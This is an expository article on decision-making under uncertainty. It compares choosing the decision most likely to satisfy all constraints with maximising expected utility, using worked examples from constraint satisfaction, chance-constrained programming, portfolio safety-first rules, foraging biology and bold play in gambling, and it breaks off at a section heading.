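# Choosing the decision most likely to satisfy the constraints, compared with maximising expected utility

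## Deciding when the requirements depend on unknown facts

Decision theory and operations research both study choices that an agent has to make before it knows all the relevant facts. Often the choice must meet requirements, and whether it does depends on the unknown facts. An oil company wants to fill every order for heating oil, but it has to schedule production before anyone knows how cold the winter will be. An investor wants to finish the year solvent, but has to buy shares before knowing how prices will move.

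One rule for these cases, the *probability criterion*, is to choose the decision with the highest probability of meeting all the requirements. The better-known *expected-utility criterion* is to score how good each possible outcome would be, weight each score by the outcome's probability, and choose the decision with the highest average. The two rules sometimes lead to different choices. Among other things, the probability criterion doesn't take into account how far a success exceeds the requirements or how bad a failure would be. When is it reasonable to consider only the probability of success?

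### Decisions, worlds and constraints

A clear statement of the probability criterion comes from constraint satisfaction, a field of computer science. A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a list of possible values for each, and constraints that rule out combinations of values. Solving it means giving every variable a value without breaking a constraint. In the ordinary version, the agent controls all the variables. *A constraint satisfaction framework for decision under uncertainty* (Fargier, Lang and colleagues, 1995) separates the variables that the agent controls from those it doesn't.

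A *decision* is a complete choice of everything the agent controls. A *parameter* is an unknown quantity that the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. A *world* assigns a value to every parameter, and the agent has a probability P(w) for each world w. A *constraint* is a requirement that a decision either meets or fails in a given world. A decision d *covers* a world w if d meets every constraint in w.

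The *probability of feasibility* of a decision, p(d), is the total probability of the worlds that d covers:

$$p(d)=\sum_{w\,:\,d\ \text{covers}\ w}P(w)$$

The probability criterion is to choose the decision d that maximises p(d). Since a decision covers a world only if it satisfies every constraint in that world, a decision that misses one constraint out of forty gets no credit for that world, just like a decision that misses all forty.

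Fargier and colleagues have good reason to insist on separating decisions from parameters. A solver that treated all the variables alike could plan a dinner by picking a menu that one guest can't stand and then setting that guest's attendance to "no", even though the planner doesn't control who attends.

### A dinner for guests who may not come

In their own example, a dinner host has to choose a wine (white or red) and a main course (turkey, beef or fish) without knowing which of three guests will come. The probabilities are 0.6 for Grandgousier, 0.9 for Gargantua and 0.5 for Pantagruel, independently of one another. Red wine does not go with fish, whoever comes. If Grandgousier comes, the main course can't be beef. If Gargantua comes, the wine has to be red, and if Pantagruel comes, the main course has to be fish. The host will learn nothing more before the shops close.

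If each of three guests either comes or stays away, there are eight possible worlds. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of what each guest does. For instance, the probability that all three come is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27.

| Who comes | Probability | Red, turkey | Red, beef | White, fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.27 | no | no | no |
| Grandgousier, Gargantua | 0.27 | yes | no | no |
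| Grandgousier, Pantagruel | 0.03 | no | no | yes |
| Grandgousier only | 0.03 | yes | no | yes |
| Gargantua, Pantagruel | 0.18 | no | no | no |
| Gargantua only | 0.18 | yes | yes | no |
| Pantagruel only | 0.02 | no | no | yes |
| Nobody | 0.02 | yes | yes | yes |
| **p(d)** | | **0.5** | **0.2** | **0.1** |

The bottom row can be computed more quickly by checking which guests must stay away for each menu to work. Red wine with turkey works exactly when Pantagruel stays away, which has probability 0.5. Red wine with beef needs both Grandgousier and Pantagruel to stay away, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. White wine with fish needs only Gargantua to stay away, but he is the guest most likely to come, so its probability is 0.1. The other menus are worse. Red wine with fish breaks the pairing rule in every world, and white wine with turkey or beef could work only if Gargantua and Pantagruel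 both stayed away, which has probability 0.05. A host who follows the probability criterion therefore serves red wine and turkey.

The three figures add up to 0.8. They need not add up to 1, because they are probabilities of overlapping events (if nobody comes, all three menus work). So p is a score for each decision, not a probability distribution over decisions. The best score is not necessarily a good one. The turkey dinner scores highest but fails half the time, mostly because Gargantua and Pantagruel both come with probability 0.45, and no menu can satisfy them both. One wants red wine, the other wants fish, and the pairing rule forbids the combination.

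The calculation also leaves out the consequences of a failed dinner. The value of p(d) is 0.5 whether Pantagruel would eat the vegetables anyway or walk out and never speak to the host again.

### Expected utility

The expected-utility criterion makes room for such differences. Let u(d, w) be the *utility* of choosing d when the world turns out to be w, that is, a number for how good the result would be. Then the expected utility of d is the probability-weighted average

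$$EU(d)=\sum_{w}P(w)\,u(d,w)$$

and the agent chooses the decision for which it is highest. The sum runs over all the worlds, including those in which the decision breaks a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes expected utility theory as the orthodox normative theory of decision, meaning the standard account of how a rational agent ought to choose.

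*Decision Theory*, a formal introduction for philosophers, gives an example of crossing town when heavy and light traffic are equally likely. Taking the bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, while walking is worth −1 in either. The bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, which is higher than −1 for walking, so the traveller should take the bus.

If the same traveller's only requirement is that the trip be worth at least −1, walking meets it in both worlds, so p(walk) = 1. The bus meets it only in light traffic, so p(bus) = 0.5, and the traveller walks under the probability criterion. If the requirement is instead that the trip be worth at least 0, walking never meets it and the bus still meets it with probability 0.5, so the traveller takes the bus. The choice changes because the *threshold*, the level an outcome must reach to count as a success, has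 risen from −1 to 0, while the probabilities and utilities have stayed the same.

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson wrote that someone who maximises expected utility cannot generally also maximise the probability of some gain: "No slave can serve two independent masters." The word "generally" allows for exceptions, which turn out to matter.

### Three problems that look alike

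Maximising p(d) is easy to confuse with two other problems that use the same ingredients.

In a *chance-constrained* problem the agent optimises something else, usually cost, and requires only that the constraints hold with at least a stated probability. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, write the general form as a cost to minimise subject to a success probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the probability of violation that the agent will tolerate. In the notation used above:

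$$\min_d\ \text{cost}(d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p(d)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

Here p(d) is used only as a threshold. Among the decisions that meet it, the agent chooses the one with the lowest cost, and a higher probability of success adds no value. Under the probability criterion, cost doesn't matter unless the agent includes a budget as another constraint.

Suppose fish is the cheapest main course, turkey is the most expensive, beef is in between, and the wines cost the same. A host who wants the cheapest menu with at least a 0.15 probability of suiting everyone should serve red wine with beef. The choice changes to white wine with fish if the host lowers the minimum probability to 0.1, and to red wine with turkey if the host raises it to 0.5. No menu meets a minimum of 0.6. A host who maximises p(d) serves turkey in every case and doesn't need to set a minimum.

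A *joint* chance constraint sets a minimum for p(d), the probability that all the requirements hold together, while *individual* chance constraints set a separate minimum for each requirement. With red wine and beef, Grandgousier's requirement holds with probability 0.4, Pantagruel's with probability 0.5 and the rest for certain. A host who asked for at least 0.4 on each requirement separately would accept this menu, even though all the requirements hold together with probability only 0.2. Geng and Xie describe a cautious way to replace a joint constraint with individual ones. The probability that at least one requirement fails is never more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities, so an agent with five requirements can keep the total risk within 5% by limiting each requirement's failure probability to 1%. This may exclude some decisions that satisfy the joint constraint.

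The remaining problem is to satisfy the constraints in every possible world, which engineers often call *robust optimisation*. In *Mixed constraint satisfaction*, Fargier, Lang and Schiex (1996) call a decision that does this "strong universal". Their definition needs only a list of which worlds are possible, not their probabilities. The dinner has no such decision, but if Pantagruel were certain to stay away, red wine with turkey would be one, because it would work whoever else came. When a strong universal decision exists, its p(d) is 1, so the probability criterion selects it or another decision that is just as safe. When none exists, requiring safety in every world doesn't help the host choose.

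Chance constraints relax that demand by letting the decision-maker break the constraints with a small probability, which is how *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) gets from the robust problem to the chance-constrained one. *Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) contains an intermediate case, in which a problem counts as satisfiable if some decision meets all the constraints with a probability of at least θ. This is a yes-or-no question, with no cost to minimise. An agent that knows the highest attainable p(d) can answer it for every θ.

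The labels used in the literature are not much help in telling which problem a paper solves, so it is safer to check what the paper maximises than to go by its title. *Probability Maximization with Random Linear Inequalities* (Bardakci, Lagoa and Shanbhag, 2018) maximises the probability that a random inequality holds, without setting a minimum probability, but still places the problem under the "umbrella" of chance-constrained optimisation. *Large Language Model-Based Automatic Formulation for Stochastic Optimization Models* (2025) gives the threshold α two conflicting meanings. Its formula requires the constraints to hold with probability at least α, but the key below the formula defines α as the acceptable probability of violation.

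### Where the rule comes from

The idea of maximising a probability of success is at least as old as modern portfolio theory. In 1952 A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule, under which investors choose the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster, meaning final wealth below a level fixed in advance. The version that Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) study in *Roy’s Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* also requires expected final wealth to be no lower than that level. Apart from this side condition, Roy's rule is the probability criterion with a single constraint, because minimising the probability of falling short of the level is the same as maximising the probability of reaching it. Harry Markowitz published a rival account in the same year. According to *Comment* (2009), a reply to a paper on safety-first investing, both theories explain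 why investors spread their money over many assets, but Markowitz's investor is maximising expected utility and Roy's is trying to survive.

Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, doubted that people can carry out the calculations that expected utility requires, and suggested replacing a fine scale of pay-offs with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house might treat any price below $15,000 as unsatisfactory and not distinguish among the prices above it. Simon also noticed that this turns a goal into a constraint, because "get the highest pay-off" becomes "get a pay-off above this amount", which is one more inequality for a plan to satisfy. Despite this similarity to the probability criterion, Simon's rule was to look for an option whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory, which is the every-world problem. If the search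 fails, Simon's agent lowers its aspirations or looks for new options, rather than choosing the option most likely to succeed. The article does not use the word *satisficing*, Simon's term for seeking an option that is good enough instead of the best.

Chance constraints were developed after the every-world approach failed in practice. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall the original task of planning heating-oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey. They first modelled it as a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst, but that meant crediting the weather with "clairvoyant malevolence". The company had also failed on several occasions to supply all demand, even though its policy was to do so. The planners needed chance constraints to express a policy that holds almost all the time. Geng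 and Xie date the first chance-constrained program to 1958.

In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) compared three objectives for a planner facing chance constraints: maximising expected value (the "E model"), minimising variance (the "V model") and maximising the probability of meeting a target (the "P model"). They offered the P model as a way to study Simon's satisficing alongside more traditional objectives, and this is probably where the two ideas began to merge. In the later survey by Charnes and colleagues, the P model minimises the probability that cost reaches a set level. The planner therefore maximises the probability of meeting one target, while the other requirements remain chance constraints, each with its own minimum probability.

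The 1995 paper dropped the separate pass marks. Fargier and colleagues treated meeting every requirement as a single event, success, and gave an algorithm that searches for the decision most likely to achieve it. They call choosing this decision "a reasonable strategy" for an agent that will learn nothing more before it has to act.

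## When the two criteria agree and when they part

A decision's expected utility depends on its probability of satisfying the constraints, how good the outcome is when it satisfies them, and how bad the outcome is when it doesn't. The two criteria can therefore disagree when decisions differ in how good their successes are or how bad their failures are.

### Splitting expected utility into success and failure

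Let G(d) be the average utility of decision d in the worlds that it covers, weighting each world by its probability, and let L(d) be the same average in the worlds that it doesn't cover. The decision succeeds with probability p(d) and otherwise fails, so

$$EU(d)=p(d)\,G(d)+(1-p(d))\,L(d)$$

If d never succeeds, G(d) is undefined, but p(d) is 0, so any value of G(d) gives the same total. The same is true of L(d) when d always succeeds.

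To compare two decisions a and b, imagine a hybrid that succeeds as often as a, but whose successes and failures are worth as much on average as b's. Its expected utility is p(a)G(b) + (1 − p(a))L(b). Moving from b to the hybrid changes only how often the agent succeeds. Moving from the hybrid to a changes only what the successes and failures are worth. Adding up the changes gives

$$\begin{aligned}EU(a)-EU(b)=\;&(p(a)-p(b))\,(G(b)-L(b))\\&+p(a)\,(G(a)-G(b))\\&+(1-p(a))\,(L(a)-L(b))\end{aligned}$$

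Suppose a is the decision more likely to succeed. The first line is the benefit of succeeding more often, which is the extra probability of success multiplied by the difference in utility between b's average success and its average failure. The second line is how much better a's successes are than b's on average, multiplied by a's probability of success. The third line is the same comparison for failures, multiplied by a's probability of failure. An agent who follows the probability criterion considers only whether p(a) − p(b) is positive.

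In the dinner example, red wine with turkey suits everyone with probability 0.5 and red wine with beef with probability 0.2. Suppose a failed dinner is worth 0 to the host, a successful turkey dinner 10 and a successful beef dinner 30. Then turkey has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and beef has 0.2 × 30 = 6, so beef maximises expected utility while turkey maximises the probability of success. White wine with fish, which works with probability 0.1, would reach only 3 even if it were also worth 30. Beef has a higher expected utility than turkey when a successful beef dinner is worth more than 25, because 0.2 × 25 = 5, the expected utility of turkey.

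With turkey as a and beef as b, the formula gives 0.3 × 30 = 9 for succeeding more often, 0.5 × (10 − 30) = −10 for the less valuable successes and 0 for the failures, a total of −1. With beef as a, it gives −3 + 4 + 0 = 1. The totals match apart from the sign, but the parts don't, because each calculation multiplies the difference in reliability by the value of success with menu b, which is 30 for beef and 10 for turkey. How much of the gap is due to reliability therefore depends on which decision is the baseline. Defenders of the two criteria disagree about whether the host may reasonably ignore the difference between 10 and 30.

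### When all successes are equally good

The criteria agree for every possible set of decisions if utility takes only two values, with the higher one for success. A *step utility* assigns 1 to success and 0 to failure, so G(d) = 1, L(d) = 0 and EU(d) = p(d). If success is instead worth 70 and failure −5, then EU(d) = −5 + 75p(d), which also ranks decisions by p(d).

No other kind of utility function guarantees this for all decisions. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, report this result from their own earlier work on automated planners, which are programs that look for a course of action to reach a goal. To see why it holds, suppose that failure is worth 0 and that one kind of success is worth 10 and another 12. A 0.95 chance of the first has an expected utility of 9.5, while a 0.9 chance of the second has 10.8, so the decision less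 likely to succeed has the higher expected utility. The same reversal would occur if the successes were worth 10 and 10.1, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.949. Differences in value between failures can also cause it.

Planning researchers nevertheless usually treated success as two-valued. Haddawy and Hanks surveyed three conferences from the 1990s and found 67 papers that presented planning algorithms and defined success clearly. In 55 of them, success depended only on whether the plan achieved the goal. The result also assumes that the goal is fixed in advance. If the target is itself uncertain, one can interpret expected utility as the probability of meeting it, an idea that *Utility-Probability Duality* traces to Castagnoli and LiCalzi (1996) and Bordley and LiCalzi (2000).

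When an agent is comparing only a few decisions, the two criteria agree if G(d) and L(d) have constant values G and L across those decisions, with G greater than L. The difference formula then reduces to (p(a) − p(b))(G − L), which is positive exactly when a is more likely to succeed than b. The utility function doesn't have to be two-valued, because individual successes can differ in utility as long as their average is the same for each decision.

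Equal averages are rarer than one might expect, because different decisions cover different worlds. Suppose the host values a successful dinner at one point per guest and a failed dinner at 0. Turkey works when Pantagruel stays away, and the average number of guests is then 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. White wine with fish works when Gargantua stays away, for an average of 1.1 guests. Beef works only when Gargantua is the sole possible guest, for an average of 0.9. So G differs between the menus even though the host doesn't care about the food itself.

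The criteria still agree in this case. Turkey has the highest probability of success and the most valuable successes, and all failures are worth 0, so it also has the highest expected utility. More generally, if each rival's successes are better than its failures, the criteria can disagree only if some rival has better successes or milder failures, on average, than the decision most likely to succeed.

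### Making failure expensive

Another way to bring the criteria together is to make failure much worse. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and M, and subtract a penalty K from the utility of every failure. Since d fails with probability 1 − p(d), its new expected utility is EU(d) − K(1 − p(d)). The difference between a and b becomes

$$EU(a)-EU(b)+K\,(p(a)-p(b))$$

The original difference EU(a) − EU(b) is at least −M. If a's probability of success is higher than b's by at least δ, the penalty adds at least Kδ to that difference. Any K above M/δ therefore makes a the better choice. If a leads every rival by at least δ, then for such a K it is the best decision under both criteria.

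In the dinner example, M is 30 and turkey's probability of satisfying the constraints is 0.3 higher than beef's, so a penalty K above 30/0.3 = 100 is sure to make turkey score higher. A much smaller penalty is enough here because beef's original advantage is only 1, rather than the maximum of 30. Turkey scores higher when 0.3K exceeds 1, which means K must be above 10/3. With a penalty of 4, for example, turkey scores 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 and beef scores 6 − 0.8 × 4 = 2.8.

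Freire and Delgado (2017) give a bound in *GUBS* that falls between these figures. They assume that failures have the lowest possible utility before the penalty, which is true of the dinner. The expected utility of b is then at most p(b)M, so a penalty above p(b)M/(p(a) − p(b)) is enough. For turkey against beef, the bound is 0.2 × 30/0.3 = 20.

The proof doesn't depend on where the penalty comes from. Suppose an agent's successes are all worth between 8 and 10 and its failures between 0 and 2. This is the same as starting with utilities between 0 and 2 and adding 8 to every success, which has the same effect on choices as subtracting 8 from every failure. So if one decision's probability of success is higher than another's by more than 2/8 = 0.25, its expected utility is higher too. An agent who knows only these rough ranges can sometimes reject a decision without working out its expected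 utility. Haddawy and Hanks use a similar argument to let a planner discard a half-finished plan when no way of completing it could be better than another plan.

Bigger penalties matter most in problems with a point of no return. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) study agents that take a series of actions with uncertain results and may enter a state from which they can't reach the goal. In one of their examples, someone with a ticket for a concert in another city remembers the concert only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time, while a much cheaper airline journey includes a connection that the traveller might miss. Kolobov and colleagues say that the traveller should take the airline, since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket. If the jet cost $20,000 more and raised the chance of arriving on time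 by 0.3, hiring it would be justified only if missing the concert cost more than about $67,000.

There is provably always a finite penalty for failure above which minimising expected cost leads to the same choices as maximising the probability of reaching the goal and breaking ties by cost. Below that penalty, an agent that minimises expected cost may accept a poor chance of success. For example, one action might cost 1 and reach the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of 4, the unreliable action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the reliable one. With any smaller penalty, it prefers the unreliable action.

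Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the penalty, but say it is usually easy to guess. In their tests, a penalty of 500 was large enough for all 21 benchmark problems. A principled choice is difficult because using the bound M/δ requires knowing the lead δ, and an agent who knows δ has already found the decision most likely to succeed.

Freire and Delgado prove that no single penalty works for every problem. However large K is, there can be a problem in which the safest decision is too little safer than another, or sacrifices too much else, for the penalty K to make the agent choose it. Even within one problem, there may be no sufficient penalty if the agent can vary its decision continuously. Someone who can always buy a little more safety for a little more money will generally stop short of maximum safety, whatever the penalty, because the last dollar adds almost none.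 But by the same argument as before, maximising expected utility with penalty K never gives up more than M/K in the probability of success, which is one percentage point when M = 30 and K = 3,000.

Making the penalty infinite doesn't help, because expected cost then can't rank plans that all carry some risk of incurring it. In another of Kolobov and colleagues' examples, a group planning to climb Mount Everest places an infinite value on their own lives. Every route to the top carries some risk of death, so every route has an infinite expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues propose choosing the plan with the highest probability of reaching the summit and using cost only to break ties. That is a sensible way to choose a route but not to decide whether to go, because staying at home has no chance of reaching the summit and so scores the same as certain death on the probability criterion.

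The two criteria can also disagree when the agent prefers every success to every failure. This happened in the original dinner, where both successful menus were worth more than any failure. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* draws the same distinction between giving success priority over failure and maximising the probability of success. Freire and Delgado show how large the gap in the probability of success can be when the penalty is as large as the whole original range of utilities, so that no failure is better than any success. The decision with the highest expected utility could then succeed only slightly more than half the time, even when another decision is certain to succeed.

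That is a worst case, and like the bound of 100 for the dinner, it can be far from the result in a particular problem. Freire and Delgado simulated an agent trying to cross a river with a waterfall downstream. It could walk to a distant bridge and cross safely, or save time by swimming. With the penalty equal to the range of utilities, the best plan still got the agent across with a probability above 0.96 at all three current strengths they tried.

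Penalties reproduce a chance constraint less reliably. Suppose the host finds a stew that only Grandgousier can't eat, which works with probability 0.4 and is worth 13 if it does. Its expected utility is 5.2, between turkey's 5 and beef's 6. A host who wants the highest expected utility among menus with at least a 0.4 chance of success should serve the stew, but no penalty leads to that choice. Beef is best for penalties below 10/3 and turkey for penalties above it, and at 10/3, where they tie, the stew scores less than either. *Vulcan* (2018), a paper on planning under chance constraints, gives a sequential example with the same property. Branda (2013), in *On relations between chance constrained and penalty function problems under discrete distributions*, proves that the two kinds of problem are asymptotically equivalent, but a result about the limit doesn't guarantee a matching penalty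 for a particular minimum such as 0.4.

### Risk above and below the threshold

Many problems have a single constraint, that some quantity such as profit reach a threshold t. If the quantity is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of success is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Since Φ always increases, maximising the probability of success means maximising (μ − t)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. (When the quantity is an investment's return and t is the return on a riskless asset, this is the Sharpe ratio used in finance.)

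Let decision A have mean 6 and standard deviation 2, and let B have mean 10 and standard deviation 8.

| Threshold | p(A) | p(B) | More likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.933 | 0.809 | A |
| 4.67 | 0.748 | 0.748 | tie |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.599 | B |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.401 | B |

The option most likely to meet the threshold changes from A to B where (6 − t)/2 = (10 − t)/8, which gives t = 14/3, or about 4.67. An agent whose utility equals the quantity chooses B at every threshold, because 10 is more than 6. The criteria therefore disagree when the threshold is below 4.67 and agree when it is above.

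The difference formula shows why the two criteria disagree at a threshold of 3. A succeeds more often, which adds 1.75 to its expected utility relative to B's, and its failures are milder (2.1 on average, against −1.4 for B), which adds 0.24. But A's successes average only 6.3, against 12.7 for B, which subtracts 5.98. The total is 6 − 10 = −4, apart from rounding.

Two decisions with a mean of 10 and standard deviations of 2 and 8 differ only in risk. At a threshold of 3, the steadier one succeeds with probability above 0.999 and the riskier one with probability 0.809. At a threshold of 12, the probabilities are 0.159 and 0.401. When the mean is above the threshold, a wider spread mainly increases the chance of falling short. When the mean is below the threshold, an average result is a failure, so a wider spread helps by making unusually good results more likely. The equally likely bad results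 do no extra harm because the agent would have failed anyway.

This is why the probability criterion favours caution at low thresholds and risk at high ones. A and B also have different means, so the criterion switches from A to B before the threshold reaches either mean. Just above 4.67, B's wide spread still lowers its chance of meeting the threshold, but its higher mean more than makes up for this. Above 6, A's narrow spread becomes a disadvantage, and above 10, B's wide spread becomes an advantage.

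A large standard deviation therefore doesn't always make a decision unsafe. *An Expected Gain-Confidence Limit Criterion for Portfolio Selection* makes this point about investments by calculating a floor, the mean minus k standard deviations, for a chosen k. With k = 1, A's floor is 4 and B's is 2. With k = 0.5, A's floor is 5 and B's is 6, so B looks safer despite having four times the standard deviation. At k = 2/3 both floors are 4.67, which is the threshold A and B are equally likely to meet. Choosing by the floor means fixing the probability of success and maximising the level that can be reached with it, whereas the probability criterion fixes the level and maximises the probability of reaching it.

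The agent's appetite for risk can become extreme if it is free to design its own gamble. *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) examines investors who want the highest probability of reaching a target wealth by a set date, and describes their best strategy as essentially all-or-nothing. An investor who has $60, needs $100 and can bet at fair odds does best with a gamble that pays $100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Money beyond the target doesn't improve the chance of reaching it, and neither does money left over after a miss. An investor who starts with $100 wouldn't gamble at all.

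The behaviour above the mean also reveals a weakness of the normal model. *Approximation Algorithms for Route Planning with Nonlinear Objectives* (Yang and Nikolova, 2015) considers a driver choosing the route most likely to meet a deadline, including when every route takes too long on average. Suppose the deadline is 30 minutes and the direct route takes 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of arriving on time is about 0.02. If the driver adds a detour that takes an independent random time, with a mean of 1 minute and a standard deviation of 2.83, the whole journey has a mean of 33 and a standard deviation of 3, and the calculated chance rises to 0.16.

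A real detour can't make anyone arrive earlier. The calculation goes wrong because a normal distribution with these figures gives the detour a 36% chance of taking negative time. So when the threshold is far from the mean, an apparent benefit of risk is worth checking, because it may come from the shape of the assumed distribution rather than from the situation. Yang and Nikolova allow routes that repeat roads. For some objectives, going round a loop once more always improves the score, so they need an extra restriction, such as a limit on the number of road segments.

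Biologists have applied the same reasoning to animals that must find enough food to survive. According to the *energy budget rule*, an animal should prefer a steady food source when its expected intake exceeds its needs and a variable one when its expected intake falls short. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) describes the original experiments with yellow-eyed juncos. The birds chose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a fluctuating number but the same average. They preferred the constant feeder when well supplied with energy and the fluctuating one when short of it.

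De Agrò and colleagues also note a correction by Lim and others, who argue that animals with very large or very small energy budgets should be indifferent to risk. Similarly, the choice between A and B in the normal example hardly matters at a threshold of −30, where both are almost certain to succeed, or at 60, where both are almost certain to fail.

Evidence that animals follow the rule is mixed. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that rats spent less time at variable food patches than at steady ones when the journey between patches was short, and equal time when it was long. Longer journeys make food harder to get, so the change was in the predicted direction, but the rats didn't come to prefer risk. De Agrò and colleagues found that ants avoided risk even after their colonies had gone four days without food. Of 64 ants,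 58 first chose a steady feeder over a variable one with the same average sugar concentration, and in another test 48 of 64 did so even though the variable feeder had the higher average. De Agrò and colleagues suspected that ants perceive sweetness on a roughly logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from medium to high seem smaller than it is. When they adjusted the concentrations to balance on that scale, the ants showed no clear preference. An animal can thus avoid risk because of how it perceives rewards, with no survival threshold involved.

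### Meeting every constraint or meeting most of them

Ranking decisions by the average number of constraints they meet can give a very different order from ranking them by the probability of meeting them all. Suppose there are three constraints. Under decision a, all three hold with probability 0.6, and otherwise all three fail. Under decision b, exactly one fails in every world, though which one varies. Decision b meets more constraints on average (2 compared with 1.8), but its probability of meeting all three is 0, compared with 0.6 for decision a.

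| | Probability of meeting all three | Average number met |
|---|---|---|
| Decision a | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Decision b | 0 | 2 |

An agent who maximises the average number of constraints met chooses b, which never succeeds. This average is an expected utility with one point for each constraint met, so the difference formula applies. Every success scores 3, so the decisions can differ only in how often they succeed and how many constraints they meet when they fail. Decision a's more frequent success adds 0.6 × (3 − 2) = 0.6 to the difference. Its failures meet no constraints while b's meet two, which adds 0.4 × (0 − 2) = −0.8. The total is −0.2, the difference between a's average of 1.8 and b's average of 2.

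Which measure is better depends on whether satisfying only some of the constraints has value. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of asking someone to fetch three books from the library, and to bring the other two if one is checked out. In that case the average number of books fetched is the more useful measure, at least if the books are equally important. A traveller who needs a passport, a visa and a ticket can't make the trip with only two of them, so the probability of having all three is more useful.

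The average does put limits on the probability. If a decision meets m of n constraints on average, then

$$m-(n-1)\;\le\;p(d)\;\le\;\frac{m}{n}$$

The upper limit holds because a success meets all n constraints, so the average is at least n times the probability of success. The lower limit holds because a failure meets at most n − 1, so an average above n − 1 is possible only if the decision sometimes succeeds. An average of 2 out of 3 allows any probability of success from 0 to 0.67, while an average of 2.9 out of 3 requires a probability between 0.9 and 0.97. The average is therefore a poor guide to the probability of success unless it is close to the maximum.

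The dinner has four constraints, one for each of the three guests and one for the pairing of wine and food. A guest who stays away counts as satisfied. Red wine with turkey meets 3.5 constraints on average, the most of any menu, and is also the most likely to meet all four. The two measures rank some of the other menus differently. Red wine with fish satisfies every guest in every world but always breaks the pairing rule, so it meets exactly 3 constraints and never all four. Red wine with beef averages 2.9 but meets all four a fifth of the time.

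## The case for maximising the probability of success

The simplest argument for the probability criterion is that some choices are pass or fail, like the trip that needs a passport, a visa and a ticket. In those cases, maximising expected utility leads to the same choice. Defenders of the criterion also have arguments for cases where the stakes are less clear-cut, but some of these support something slightly different.

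### A debt that must be paid in full

A gambler has $25 and owes $100 to a loan shark who doesn't accept partial payments. The only way to raise the money is a casino game that pays even money, and the gambler wins each bet with probability 0.4. How much should the gambler stake?

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when each bet is unfair, no strategy has a better chance of reaching the target than *bold play*. The bold gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Siegrist explains the result in *How to Gamble If You Must*. Here the gambler stakes $25 and, after a win, stakes all $50. Two wins in a row pay the debt, so the probability of success is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

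A more cautious gambler might stake the same small amount each time. If the gambler starts with x times the stake and needs a times the stake, the probability of reaching the target before going broke is

$$\frac{1.5^{x}-1}{1.5^{a}-1}$$

where 1.5 is the probability of losing a bet divided by the probability of winning it (0.6/0.4). With $5 stakes, x is 5 and a is 20.

| Stake | Probability of reaching $100 | Average total staked |
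|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 0.16 | $45 |
| $25 each time | 0.12 | $63 |
| $5 each time | 0.002 | $124 |
| $1 each time | 0.00000000000006 | $125 |

The last column shows why small stakes do so badly. The gambler loses an average of 20 cents for every dollar staked. Play ends with either $100 or nothing, so the average final amount is $100 times the probability of success. If T is the average total staked, the probability of success is therefore (25 − 0.2T)/100. Under bold play the gambler stakes $25 and then, with probability 0.4, stakes $50, so T = 25 + 0.4 × 50 = 45 and the probability of success is 0.16. A gambler who stakes $1 at a time bets the same money many times over, and on average loses almost all of it.

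A gambler who maximises expected money wouldn't bet at all, because bold play turns $25 into an average of $16. But keeping the $25 guarantees that the debt goes unpaid, so a gambler who maximises the probability of paying it would play boldly. The two disagree only about whether to play. If the casino made everyone continue until they had $100 or nothing, both would play boldly, because the average final amount would be proportional to the probability of success.

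The probability criterion can also favour small stakes. Siegrist proves that when the odds are fair or better, and stakes must be whole dollars, staking $1 at a time is an optimal strategy. If the gambler won each bet with probability 0.6, $1 stakes would reach $100 with probability above 0.9999. Bold play would still need two wins in a row, so it would succeed with probability 0.36.

Even in an unfair game, bold play can be a mistake if the casino limits the stakes. Schweinsberg (2004) describes how in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose a gambler has $49, wants $100 and can stake at most $30. If the gambler stakes $30 and loses, $19 is left, and three wins would bring only $38, $68 and $98. If the gambler stakes $29 and loses, $20 is left, and three wins would bring $40, $70 and $100. If each bet is unlikely enough to succeed, needing one win fewer after a loss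 makes $29 the better stake. Schweinsberg proves that when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, always staking as much as possible is not optimal at any unfair odds.

An obvious objection to the argument is that almost every outcome is worth something. The $25 might buy a bus ticket out of town. Suppose paying the debt is worth 1 to the gambler and losing everything is worth 0. Bold play is then worth 0.16, so a gambler who values leaving with the $25 at more than 0.16 should leave. The argument therefore doesn't need all failures to be equally bad, but the differences between them must be small compared with what the agent could gain by succeeding, and smaller still when the chance of success is poor.

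### Requirements set by someone else

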